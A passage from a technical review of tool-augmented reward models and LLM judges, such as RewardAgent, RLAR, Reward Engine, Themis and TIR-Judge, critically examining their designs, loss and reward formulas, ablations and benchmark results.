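An ablation gives a better idea of what the tools contributed. Peng and colleagues replaced each agent in turn with a single prompt that asked the same backbone to score the response directly. With GPT-4o mini, replacing the instruction-following agent cut agreement on IFBench from 75.5% to 60.4%. This is fairly good evidence that running code helps, though the agent also extracted the constraints in a separate step, which may have helped by itself. Replacing the factuality agent cut agreement on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 54.0%.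 No search was involved, so the whole difference must come from the scaffold, which makes the model find the disputed claims and then gather evidence on them.

The router turned out to be a weak point, especially with the smaller backbone. Peng and colleagues compared it with an ideal router that always chose the factuality agent on RM-Bench and JudgeBench and the instruction-following agent on IFBench:

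| Backbone | Router | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Its own | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ideal | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Its own | 66.4% | 52.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ideal | 79.5% | 73.1% | 68.5% |

With Llama 3 8B, better routing alone would have added 20 points on JudgeBench. Surprisingly, the smaller backbone then does better than GPT-4o mini. The comparison doesn't separate cases where the router failed to call the right agent from cases where it called an unnecessary one that added noise. A developer who knows that every prompt will be of one type can skip the router and always run the matching check.

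RewardAgent's scores were also useful for choosing training data. Peng and colleagues had the language model Zephyr-7B write eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, then trained it to favour the highest-scoring response to each instruction over the lowest-scoring one. With scores from ArmoRM alone, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 54.8% to 51.6%. With scores from RewardAgent using the Llama backbone, it rose to 55.3%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model reached 58.2% when trained with RewardAgent and 52.7% when trained with ArmoRM.

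### What a weight of 1 means

A weighted sum can give either response the win, depending on the weight. Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.1 and response B a score of 1.4. A is better written, but a factuality tool finds support for only 40% of its claims, compared with 90% of B's. With λ at 1, the totals are:

| Tool weight | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
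| 0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | A |
| 1 | 2.1 + 0.4 = 2.5 | 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3 | A |
| 2 | 2.1 + 0.8 = 2.9 | 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2 | B |

The result changes at a weight of (2.1 − 1.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.4, where the tool's advantage for B cancels the reward model's advantage for A.

The effect of a tool weight of 1 depends on how widely the reward model spreads its scores. Reward models learn only from differences between scores, and two models can rank every response identically but spread their scores differently. If a second model gave A 4.2 and B 2.8, the crossover would move to a tool weight of 2.8, and A would win at a weight of 2 by 5.0 to 4.6. If a reward model's scores differed by only a few hundredths, a tool score of 0 or 1 would decide almost every comparison by itself.

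Anyone who swaps the reward model has to set the weights again. The developer can sensibly start by putting all the scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation over a large sample of responses. They can then choose the weights that give the best agreement on one set of labelled pairs, and report the agreement on another. Peng and colleagues mention that the weights could also depend on the instruction, but leave this for future work. The idea makes sense, since a wrong date matters more in a history answer than in a birthday poem.

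### Sums and vetoes

Any weighted sum lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. This is a particular problem in training, because a tool score usually has a maximum of 1 while a reward model's score has no fixed upper limit. Training may therefore raise the total more easily by slightly increasing the reward model's score than by making the responses factually correct.

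A hard veto prevents this trade. For example, any response with a factuality score below 0.5 could lose automatically. Response A would then lose regardless of its reward model score, and the reward model would rank only the responses that passed.

When any failed check can veto a response, one false alarm is enough to reject a good one. If each check wrongly fails 5% of good responses and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good responses pass ten checks. If the results are summed instead, one false alarm lowers a good response's score by a fraction of a point, and the response may still win.

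A veto can also leave a model in training with nothing to learn from. If all its attempts at a hard task fail the check and get the same minimum reward, the reward doesn't steer training towards the attempt that came closest.

I think the choice should depend on both the requirement and the check.

A veto suits a strict requirement that a program can test reliably, such as valid JSON or a word limit. A weighted sum suits evidence that comes in degrees or is often wrong, such as the share of claims that search results support. A judge can use both, rejecting responses that break the word limit and adding a weighted score for factual accuracy.

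The Evaluation Agent's final prompt is a third option, with no explicit weight or veto. The model can treat a trivial error as trivial, which a fixed formula can't. But nobody can look up or adjust how much the tool result counts.

### RLAR: writing and fetching checks

Peng and colleagues built two verification agents by hand and described them to the router. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with one general reward model and adds to its collection of checks while a model is in training. For each query, an agent (whose default backbone is GPT-5) decides whether the collection already contains a suitable check. If it does, the agent selects it by matching the task to the stored descriptions.

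If no existing check fits, RLAR can write a new one in Python, such as a script that extracts the final number from a solution and compares it with the reference answer. Or it can search Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, for a specialised reward model with fewer than ten billion parameters, and write the code to run it.

RLAR wrote 118 scripts, of which 112 (94.9%) were executable, meaning that they loaded, accepted one small made-up example and returned a number without crashing. This is weak evidence that the scripts were correct. Some are named after checks a program can handle, such as "Exact_Numeric_Match", but others are named "Politeness_Constraint" and "Clarity", and it is much harder to write a program that measures these qualities than one that just returns a number.

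Fetching models was less reliable. RLAR deployed 10 of the 21 models it retrieved (47.6%). Of the others, six had the wrong architecture, three had inadequate documentation and two were too large. Feng, Wang and colleagues also warn that RLAR relies on the description that comes with a model, so a developer could get a model used by describing it falsely.

Learned reward models handled 96.4% of the calls during training, and one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, handled 52.5%. So RLAR mostly chose among reward models and seldom used its scripts. Yet when Feng, Wang and colleagues switched off script writing, results in mathematics and coding dropped significantly. This is hard to reconcile with the call counts, since those two subjects made up about half of the training examples listed for the main experiment.

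For choosing among reward models, there is a cleaner test. Feng, Wang and colleagues took 400 items from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three worse ones, and the recorded scores of 50 reward models. For each item, an LLM had to predict which reward model would get it right:

| Method | Items correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice of reward model | 78.39% |
| Best single reward model | 87.19% |
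| GPT-4o chooses | 88.19% |
| GPT-5.1 chooses | 90.44% |
| Average of the top 2 models' scores | 87.44% |
| Average of the top 10 | 77.89% |
| Average of all 50 | 51.51% |

Choosing with GPT-5.1 beat the best single model by 3.25 points, or about 13 items. The gain is modest and the sample small, though a stronger backbone did choose better. Averaging performed much worse as the number of models grew. The weaker models must be part of the reason, but unequal scales may be another, because a model with widely spread scores dominates a plain average.

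Training with rewards from RLAR worked slightly better than training with GPT-5 as a direct judge. Qwen3-8B averaged 47.16 across the test sets with RLAR and 45.85 with the GPT-5 judge, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.73 and 39.89. The reduction in compute is a more convincing advantage, since RLAR used 23.7 million GPT-5 tokens instead of about 120 million, and 72 GPU hours instead of 288. GPT-5 writes or chooses a check once, and the stored check can then score thousands of responses.

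### Reward Engine: testing the checks first

*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is for office work and similar open-ended tasks, where an agent may produce a report or a spreadsheet and many different results would be acceptable. It tests each check on labelled examples before relying on it, because a script that runs without crashing may still read the wrong column of a spreadsheet.

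One example in Reward Engine is a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92%, although the source data gives 78%. A check that only tests whether the file exists would pass the report, and a judge influenced by the layout might too. Reward Engine writes a check that recalculates the rate from the source rows and returns a receipt with the evidence, the expected value and the value found. The receipt also distinguishes between a real violation, missing evidence and a check that failed to run, any of which could produce a plain score of 0.

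Some checks are code, and others ask a model to judge evidence that it has first located. Before using them, the system produces test cases of three kinds. Control cases should pass, error cases break the requirement on purpose, and boundary cases are near misses. Separate language models label the cases without seeing the checks. When a check disagrees with a label, the system drafts a repair, and accepts it only if:

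- every case that the checks already got right stays right;
- at least one failure is fixed;
- no case is left without a verdict.

Suppose the checks agree with the labels on 9 of 12 cases. Reward Engine would reject a repair that fixes the other three but breaks one of the nine, even though the total would rise to 11. This rule prevents repairs from undoing earlier ones, but Feng, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it also preserves agreement with wrong labels. The labels come from models, and the paper does not measure how accurate they are.

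The checks then stay fixed while the agent uses them to revise its work. Reward Engine generates three candidates in each round, one from the task description alone, and three model judges rank them. Another candidate can replace the task-only one only if it ranks higher and fails no test that the task-only one passes. This is milder than the hard veto described above, which would reject every candidate if a broken check failed them all. Here, such a check blocks none of them. However, a candidate can also win while violating a real requirement if the task-only candidate violates it too.

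Feng, Qi and colleagues tested the system on 50 office tasks from WorkBuddy Bench and 104 tasks from Claw-Eval. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on WorkBuddy and from 78.4% to 83.7% on Claw-Eval. Always delivering the revised version raised this share further, to 56.0% and 87.5%, but selection gave higher average scores. Compared with a random choice among the same candidates, selection added 1.83 points out of 100 on WorkBuddy and 2.36 on Claw-Eval. Both gains are small, but their 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

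The agreement figures call for more caution. The checks did not reverse the benchmark grader's order on 82.3% of candidate pairs from WorkBuddy and 80.5% from Claw-Eval. A tie counts as a success on this measure, so a set of checks that scored every candidate equally would get 100%. Some checks may also have been built with knowledge of the evaluated candidates, so the figures may not hold for new work.

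Reward Engine also makes many more model calls than a single run of the agent, because it drafts, tests, repairs and ranks. Feng, Qi and colleagues give no comparison at equal compute, so running the agent several times with the same compute and having a simple judge choose among the attempts might work as well.

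## Training a reward model to call tools before it scores

Prompts and routers don't change the backbone's weights, so a model that calls tools badly will keep calling them badly. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model, Themis, to use tools. Themis decides whether it needs a tool, calls one if so, reads the result and writes out its reasoning before it produces a score.

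Themis is history by now. Its main backbone, Vicuna-7B, is a small open chat model from 2023, and GPT-4 wrote much of its training data. Several later systems use a similar design, though, and the experiments are a good lesson in how much of a reported gain can come from the test data. (A family of reward models for code, *Themis* (2026), has the same name but is a separate project.)

### From thought to score

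For each response, Themis goes through five stages:

1. Thought: the model considers whether the response needs a tool.
2. Action: it writes the call, including the arguments.
3. Observation: the tool runs, and its result joins the trace.
4. Rationale: the model reasons about the response in the light of the results.
5. Reward: a feed-forward layer produces the score.

The first three stages can repeat if the response needs more than one call.

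In one example, a girl has 100 grapes and 60 strawberries, and gives each of two friends a fifth of each fruit. The response works out 60 − (2 × 12) as 34, so it concludes that she has 94 pieces of fruit left instead of 96. The response's calculations are already marked off in special brackets, so Themis only has to copy them into a calculator, which shows that 60 − (2 × 12) is not 34. In its rationale, Themis judges the answer to be wrong, and it gives the response a score of −4.70.

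The model's ordinary output layer generates the thought, action and rationale one token at a time. The extra layer produces the score, as in any reward model, but here it uses the whole trace as well as the question and the response. A reader can see from the trace what the model looked up and what it concluded, but the score doesn't have to match the rationale. Training teaches the model to score the preferred answer higher, and the model could in principle write a very critical rationale and still give a high score.

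### The combined loss

Themis has to learn to rank responses and to write tool traces, so Li and colleagues add a loss for each:

L_total = L_RM + α · ( Σ_t [ L_tool(t) + β · L_obs(t) ] + ω · L_rationale )

L_RM is the pairwise ranking loss of an ordinary reward model. The other terms are next-token losses, which are low when the model gives a high probability to each token of an example trace. L_tool(t) covers the tool call in round t, L_obs(t) covers the result that came back, and L_rationale covers the reasoning before the score. The three Greek letters work as switches:

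| Version | α | β | ω | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 0 | 0 | 0 | To score only; it never calls a tool |
| Full Themis | 1 | 1 | 1 | To score, call tools, predict their results and write rationales |
| Without the observation loss | 1 | 0 | 1 | The same, except for predicting the results |
| Without the rationale loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | The same, except for writing rationales |

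Suppose the ranking loss is 0.20 and the losses for the tool call, the result and the rationale are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8. The total loss is 2.70 for full Themis, 1.50 with β set to 0, 1.90 with ω set to 0, and 0.20 with α set to 0.

When β = 0, the tools still run and the model still reads their output, but it isn't trained to predict that output. Only α = 0 removes the tools, and it also removes the written reasoning.

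### The TARA data

To train Themis, Li and colleagues built the Tool-Augmented Reward Dataset, or TARA. It has 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items, each with a question, a right answer and a wrong one. The dataset covers seven tools and has an eighth category that chains two of them together.

| Category | Source of questions and right answers | Source of wrong answers | Training items | Test items |
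|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | GSM8k | GPT-4 | 877 | 154 |
| Code interpreter | HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks | StarCoder programs that failed the tests | 486 | 189 |
| Translator | MLQA, questions in seven languages | GPT-4 | 1,682 | 300 |
| Google search | WebGPT Comparisons | The same dataset | 3,932 | 134 |
| Wikipedia search | Natural Questions, queries typed into Google | GPT-4 | 5,399 | 284 |
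| Calendar | Templates | Altered right answers | 320 | 106 |
| Weather | Templates | Altered right answers | 476 | 158 |
| Calendar, then weather | Templates | Altered right answers | 432 | 144 |

(The paper prints 166 calendar test items, but only 106 fits both the stated total and the reported percentages.)

For most categories, GPT-4 also wrote the traces. It read a question and an answer and produced the thought and the tool call. People then ran the tool and recorded the result, and GPT-4, in a second role, wrote the rationale. Li and colleagues discarded traces that had an invalid format, took more than three rounds, lacked a relevant call or contained results that wouldn't parse. These filters check a trace's form, so a well-formed trace with poor reasoning could pass.

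They also deleted 1% of the observations at random during training, so that the model would learn to cope when a tool returned nothing.

### Results on the same backbone

Li and colleagues compared Themis with a plain reward model that also used Vicuna-7B. When they trained a separate model for each category, average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 94.2%. When they trained one model on everything, it rose from 75.6% to 93.3%:

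| Category | Plain reward model | Themis | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% | +3.9 |
| Code interpreter | 88.4% | 99.5% | +11.1 |
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% | +57.2 |
| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% | −7.5 |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6% | 93.3% | +0.7 |
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100.0% | +16.0 |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100.0% | +16.5 |
| Calendar, then weather | 81.3% | 99.3% | +18.1 |
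| All items | 75.6% | 93.3% | +17.7 |

The translation row looks wrong. A model that couldn't read the languages should score about 50%, but the plain model scored 33.7%, and another plain reward model, built on the much older BERT-Large, scored 22.7%. To score that low on 300 pairs, a model has to pick the wrong answer systematically. Some cue may have marked the better answer in the training pairs and the worse one in the test pairs. Wholesale mislabelling of the test pairs is less likely, because Themis got 90.9% of them right. Li and colleagues don't explain the result.

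Translation makes up about a fifth of the test items but accounts for about two-thirds of Themis's 17.7-point gain over the plain model. Without translation, the plain model would average 86.4% and Themis 93.9%, a gain of 7.5 points.

The right answers to the weather questions came from the weather service, so Themis can score 100% by calling the same service and comparing the two values. This is about the easiest check a tool could perform, though it does show that the model learned to make the call. The plain model can't look up the humidity in Sydney on a particular day in June 2023, yet it still picked the right answer 83.5% of the time. The pairs therefore contain clues that have nothing to do with tools. The altered values may have been implausible, or the training items may have given away facts about the same cities and dates. Training and test items also share templates and methods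 of making wrong answers, so a high score may not carry over to answers that real systems produce.

The mixed-tool model did worse than the plain one on Google search, the only category in which people had compared two existing answers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of sources, especially Reddit, which overlap with other categories and may have confused the model. The gap is only about ten of 134 pairs, so it could be chance. When they trained Themis on Google search alone, it beat the plain model by 76.1% to 65.1%. These results don't settle whether the search tool helped.

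Themis and the plain model share a backbone, but the 17.7-point difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The plain model scores a response directly, while Themis has learned from thousands of written traces. Li and colleagues didn't test a text-only control that writes a rationale without calling tools before it scores the response, so the difference also includes the effects of written reasoning and extra training text.

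### Ablations and larger backbones

Switching off parts of the loss gives some idea of what the training text contributed. The mixed-tool average was 93.3% with the full loss, 90.9% with β set to 0, and 89.3% with ω set to 0.

Removing either the observation loss or the rationale loss hurt accuracy most in the category that chains the calendar and the weather service, and made little difference in most others. A typical question in that category asks about the weather in a city some number of days after a given date, so the model needs the calendar's result before it can write the weather call. Accuracy dropped from 99.3% to 73.5% without the observation loss and to 68.7% without the rationale loss. Both figures are below the 81.3% of the plain model, which had no tools. So a model with the right tools can still do worse than one without them if it hasn't learned to carry a result from one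 step to the next.

Li and colleagues also tried larger versions of Vicuna. To save computation, they mostly used LoRA, which freezes the backbone and trains a small set of added weights.

| Backbone | Training | All TARA items | Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LoRA | 82.6% | 46.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | LoRA | 85.3% | 57.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | LoRA | 90.7% | 59.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | All weights | 93.3% | 64.9% |
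| Vicuna-33B | All weights | 95.2% | 73.7% |

Larger backbones did better under the same training method, but the fully fine-tuned 7B model beat the 33B model trained with LoRA. Comparing the first and last rows would therefore exaggerate the effect of size. The table also has no plain reward model at 13B or 33B, so it can't show whether tools help a stronger backbone more or less. On Google search, the fully fine-tuned 33B model scored only about a point higher than the plain 7B model.

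### Does the score follow the evidence?

A model could learn to call tools but ignore their results and score the response alone. To test this, Li and colleagues took cases that Themis had judged correctly and changed the tool's result. One question asked about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023, and the weather service had returned "Sunny", the right answer. They changed the result to "Raining", so that the answer "Sunny" now counted as wrong. They report only a marginal drop in accuracy and give no figure.

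This is good evidence that the score depended on the observation, at least in cases like the weather example. But a model that follows an altered weather report will also follow a mistaken one, so the result is no evidence that the model can tell a good observation from a bad one.

Yet Li and colleagues also describe Themis as robust to bad tool results, and give two examples. In the first, a Wikipedia search failed, and the model still rejected "Standard Mandarin" as the name of the Chinese writing system because Mandarin is a spoken language. In the second, the model generated a thought that no tool was necessary, but then called Google anyway with an empty query. Google returned dictionary definitions of "none". The model didn't use them in its rationale, and rejected the answer for failing to address the question. Both failures are obvious from the results. A false but plausible result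 is harder to spot, and the altered weather report suggests that Themis would rely on it.

### Results outside TARA

According to the paper's abstract, Themis beat Gopher 280B, a large language model from 2021, by 7.3 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, Themis scores each choice separately and picks the highest. For a question about what CERN did in 2012, it scored the discovery of the Higgs boson at 6.96 and every other choice, including that CERN had ended the world, below −21.

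On TruthfulQA, Themis scored 36.8% and Gopher 29.5%. The two differ in size, age, training and web access, so the gap is very weak evidence about the effect of tools. The plain Vicuna-7B reward model scored 30.7%, beating Gopher without tools. The like-for-like gain from tools is therefore 6.1 points, or about 50 of the 817 questions. Even that gain may be inflated, because TruthfulQA is public and a search engine may return pages that discuss its questions.

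On a set of trick questions translated from Chinese, Themis scored 73.3% and the plain model 68.0%. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers for that test, which may make them easier to spot.

Results on ordinary preference data were more modest. Li and colleagues tested the models on 150 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, straight after training on TARA. Themis scored 55.0%, little better than guessing, and the plain model scored 35.8%. After further training on 500 HH-RLHF examples, Themis rose to 70.0% and the plain model to 65.8%.

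A larger experiment combined TARA with 13,700 training pairs from WebGPT Comparisons and 50,000 from HH-RLHF. Themis then scored 69.5% on WebGPT Comparisons, against 66.7% for the plain model, and 77.6% on HH-RLHF, against 72.3%. These gains of three to five points seem a better guide to how Themis could perform on real preferences than its 17.7-point gain on TARA. A calculator or a weather service is seldom useful for judging whether an answer is harmless, so the gain on HH-RLHF may owe more to the written reasoning than to the tools. RAFT, a rival reward model without tools, scored 79.5% on HH-RLHF, though it trained on twice as many pairs from that dataset.

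### Training a chat model with Themis

Li and colleagues also used Themis as the reward in reinforcement learning. They first trained Vicuna-7B to imitate correct answers from TARA. They then used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to optimise one copy against Themis and another against the plain reward model. Human evaluators compared the two copies' answers to 200 prompts in four domains.

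The copy trained with Themis had an average win rate of 32%. Evaluators could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily lose the other 68%. Li and colleagues sometimes write the figure as "+32%", which suggests wins minus losses, and they report that their copy did better in all four domains. It improved most on factual questions and arithmetic. One prompt was to find the mileage of a car that started at 1,728 miles and used two 20-gallon tanks at 30 miles per gallon. The copy trained with Themis correctly answered 2,928, while the other made an extra division and answered 2,128.

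The result is encouraging but narrow. If the prompts were split evenly, each domain had only 50, and the training questions came from TARA, where the tools nearly always apply. The copy trained with Themis also had slightly lower perplexity (7.88 against 8.10), but perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers are true. Li and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary and warn that tool calls add delay, which is a serious problem in reinforcement learning because the reward model has to score many answers.

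### What later models kept

Later systems kept the loop of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result, but mostly dropped the separate scoring layer. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites Themis as an example of simple checks on short answers. Responses in TARA average about 50 tokens, while those in OpenReward average nearly 600. The OpenReward model reads two long responses together, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature, and states in text which response is better. Hu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning because they think imitating fixed traces makes a model less able to handle new cases.

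TIR-Judge, the code-running judge described earlier, also writes its verdict as text. Xu and colleagues cite Themis as earlier work, but they leave the interpreter's output out of the loss, equivalent to setting β to 0, in case the model memorises it. Li and colleagues found that training Themis on tool output helped, though mainly on the chained questions. The two systems differ in their tools and training, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

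*TaTToo* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning about tables. It judges each step of a solution, and its training data combine synthetic reasoning with calls to table tools.

*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for images and long documents much as TARA does. GPT-4o-mini wrote flawed answers, stronger models produced traces with tool calls, and filters removed traces with the wrong format or the wrong verdict. The model first learned to imitate the remaining traces, then trained with reinforcement learning. The two methods may be similar because both teams modelled their loop on ReAct, an earlier method that alternates between reasoning and actions.

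Ding and colleagues also tested their finished model with the tools switched off, a test that is missing for Themis. On their own benchmark, the untrained backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 46.1% without tools. The trained model scored 59.2% without tools and 64.6% with them. So 13.1 of the 18.5 points separating the finished system from its backbone remained when the tools were off.

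## Training a judge by reinforcement learning to use tools

Themis learned to call tools by imitating written traces. Reinforcement learning needs only a label for the better response, not a written trace for every item. The judge attempts each item several times, a formula scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge can find checks that were not in any example, but it also picks up any habit that the formula happens to reward.

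### How TIR-Judge learns

Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on two backbones from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The judge follows the loop of reasoning, code and output described earlier. When a script fails, the judge gets only the last line of the error message, which takes up less of its context and is usually still enough to identify the fault.

The training set has 26,361 items. Most cover mathematics (8,036 items), code (6,472), general reasoning (3,590) and instruction following (3,263), where running code may well help. The other 19% cover general helpfulness (4,000) and safety (1,000), where it seldom does. For many of the checkable items, small Qwen and Gemma models wrote the responses, and a program labelled them by comparing their answers with known solutions or by testing each constraint. People labelled the helpfulness and safety pairs. The judge scores a single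 response in nearly half the items, chooses between two in nearly half, and picks the best of several in 1,461.

The training algorithm is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which grades each attempt against other attempts at the same item. TIR-Judge makes eight attempts, and each gets an advantage:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Xu and colleagues drop any item on which all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong. They also exclude the interpreter's output from the update so that the judge doesn't memorise it.

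### What the reward formula favours

The reward has three parts, each worth 0 or 1. R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the label. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format. R_t is 1 if every piece of code runs without an error and the judge makes no more than three calls. Xu and colleagues combine them like this:

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 · I[R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

The I is an indicator, equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

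| Attempt | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, clean code, correct format | 1 × (0.1 + 0.9) | 1.0 |
| Right verdict, broken code | 1 × (0.1 + 0) | 0.1 |
| Right verdict, four calls | 1 × (0.1 + 0) | 0.1 |
| Wrong verdict, clean code | 0 × (0.1 + 0.9) | 0 |

The effect of the 0.1 depends on the rest of the group. Suppose three of eight attempts earn 1, one earns 0.1 for a right verdict with broken code, and four earn 0. The mean is 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.48, so the attempt with broken code has an advantage of −0.60, and training makes it less likely even though its verdict was right. If the other seven attempts were all wrong, its advantage would be +2.65. Training therefore reinforces any right verdict on items the judge almost never gets right, but discourages those with broken code once clean successes are common.

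The formula gives no bonus for calling a tool. A judge that gets a mathematics item right by reading alone presumably earns the full 1.0, since it has written no code that could contain an error. It therefore gains from writing code only when code makes a correct verdict more likely.

For safety and general helpfulness prompts, an extra rule gives the judge the format reward only if it makes no tool call. A correct verdict after a call earns only 0.1. Xu and colleagues want to discourage needless calls, and a script can't usually establish whether a reply is harmful or kind. But the rule also penalizes useful calls. A chat user may ask for exactly five suggestions, and a judge that counted them in Python would lose nine-tenths of its reward. Xu and colleagues also print a set of judge prompts that mention harmlessness and leave out Python. If the safety and helpfulness items used those prompts,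 the judge could tell from the wording whether to use a tool, and had less to learn about when to call one.

### The letter count, step by step

The letter-writing task from earlier needs English text, capitals throughout and at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B begins by listing two checks, the capitals and the count. It then writes a script whose main lines for the first letter are:

`count_o_a = response_a.count('O')`

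`is_upper_a = response_a == response_a.upper()`

The second line converts the letter to capitals and tests whether anything changed. The same two lines follow for the other letter. The interpreter returns the two counts and the test results, "True" for the first letter and "False" for the second, which decides between the letters. The judge reaches the right verdict after one clean call, so it would receive a reward of 1. The script counts only capital Os, which a user might not have meant, but both letters have enough Os whether or not lowercase ones count.

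Plain Qwen3-8B makes both a counting mistake and an addition mistake on the same pair. It counts two Os in "IT HAS BEEN SO LONG SINCE YOU MOVED AWAY, AND I MISS YOU TERRIBLY", which has five. It then adds up its thirteen line counts for that letter and gets 23 instead of 26, so even with correct line counts it might still have added them incorrectly.

### Copying a teacher or starting alone

An untrained backbone rarely writes good judging code, and Xu and colleagues tried two ways to address this. In one, TIR-Judge-Distill, Gemini-2.5-Flash judged the training items with a code interpreter. The backbone learned to imitate about 10,000 of Gemini's traces, all with correct verdicts, and then went through reinforcement learning.

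TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher. Its training goes through a cycle:

1. The original backbone goes straight into reinforcement learning.
2. The resulting judge makes four attempts at each prompt. Xu and colleagues discard attempts with a wrong verdict, a bad format or a code error, and keep at most one per prompt, preferring short traces with few calls. This is rejection sampling.
3. The original backbone learns to imitate the attempts that remain.
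4. That model goes through reinforcement learning again, and the cycle returns to step 2.

Xu and colleagues report results for two such rounds. The first reinforcement learning stage brought substantial gains, and later rounds added to them. Rejection sampling and imitation without reinforcement learning helped only modestly.

With the 4B backbone, Zero surprisingly beat Distill, the version with a teacher, on all six main benchmarks in pointwise judging and on four of the six in pairwise judging. With the 8B backbone, it beat Distill on only one of the six in pointwise judging and three in pairwise judging.

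They also have different strengths. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, the 8B Zero scored 84.1% on mathematics, compared with 72.7% for Distill. Distill did better on instruction following, with 58.1% to Zero's 45.6%. Neither reached 65% on factual questions, where Claude Opus 4, a large model from 2025, scored 82.7%. That gap is unsurprising because the judges' only tool is Python.

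| | Zero 8B | Distill 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Time on eight H100 processors | 29 hours | 11 hours |
| Estimated compute cost | $690 | $210 |
| Teacher's fees | $0 | $130 |
| Total | $690 | $340 |

Xu and colleagues recommend distillation when a teacher is clearly better than the student, and Zero when no better teacher exists or private data can't be sent to an outside model. Both are cheap by the standards of model training.

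### Code errors and the mix of tasks

Training reduced the number of broken scripts. Among the 8B models, syntax errors fell from 4.95% for the untrained Qwen3 with a tool to 3.65% for Distill and 1.20% for Zero. Format errors fell from 0.97% to 0.14% for Distill and 0.17% for Zero. All three models had a runtime error rate of 0.00%. That is odd for an untrained model, and Xu and colleagues don't explain it.

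They use these figures to argue that TIR-Judge learned more than the output format, since the backbone already got the format right more than 99% of the time. That seems right, but the fall in syntax errors is also small and probably accounts for little of the ten-point rise on PPE Correctness between the untrained 8B model with a tool and Zero. Most of the improvement must come from better reasoning or better-chosen checks, which error rates don't measure.

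Xu and colleagues also varied the training tasks. Judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning transferred poorly to other kinds of task, while those trained on the full mixture generalised better. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to narrow training having too few prompts that call for tools. This explanation fits the chat-only judge, but it fits the reasoning-only judge less well because mathematics offers many opportunities to run code. The reasoning-only judge may instead have lacked practice at deciding without a tool.

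### Choosing among several answers

A judge can score well on a benchmark of answer pairs and still be poor at picking a good answer from a batch. Xu and colleagues therefore ran best-of-N tests in which TIR-Judge chose among answers from other models. In the pairwise version, the judge compares answers in a knockout tournament. The main baseline was RRM-7B, a judge that reasons only in text. It has an older backbone from the Qwen2.5 family and was trained on 420,000 examples.

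AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, BigCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests instruction following. Adding up the results for all the answering models gives these success rates:

| Way of choosing | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.5% | 48.3% | 35.8% | 82.5% |
| RRM-7B, pairwise | 56.7% | 55.0% | 38.9% | 82.3% |
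| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, pointwise | 53.3% | 50.8% | 40.8% | 82.9% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, pairwise | 63.3% | 60.0% | 42.8% | 87.0% |

In pairwise judging, TIR-Judge-Zero beat RRM-7B by 3.9 points on BigCodeBench and by 5.0 and 6.7 on the two AIME sets. The pointwise version lost to RRM-7B on both AIME sets and was hardly better than a majority vote. The small gain over a majority vote makes sense because pointwise scores often tie, and Xu and colleagues broke ties by majority vote.

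TIR-Judge-Zero's gains over RRM-7B on AIME are less general than they appear from the averages, because they amount to 14 problems out of 240, all from the two weaker answering models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-32B. The two judges had identical totals on answers by Qwen-3-32B in thinking mode and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. Those models already solved most of the problems in a single attempt, so a judge could add little. The improvement on BigCodeBench is better evidence, with 134 more successes out of 3,417 and gains for all three answering models. But TIR-Judge and RRM-7B differ in backbone and training as well as in tools. Comparing TIR-Judge with a version trained without code execution is a better test of the interpreter, and in that comparison code helped on reasoning but not on chat or safety.

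### AgentV-RL: checking a solution in both directions

A judge that reads a long solution from start to finish can miss an early mistake and then accept the later steps because they follow from it. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having two agents check each mathematical solution. The forward agent starts from the premises and tests whether each step is enough to establish the next. The backward agent starts from the final answer, identifies what must be true for it to hold, and traces those conditions back to the question.

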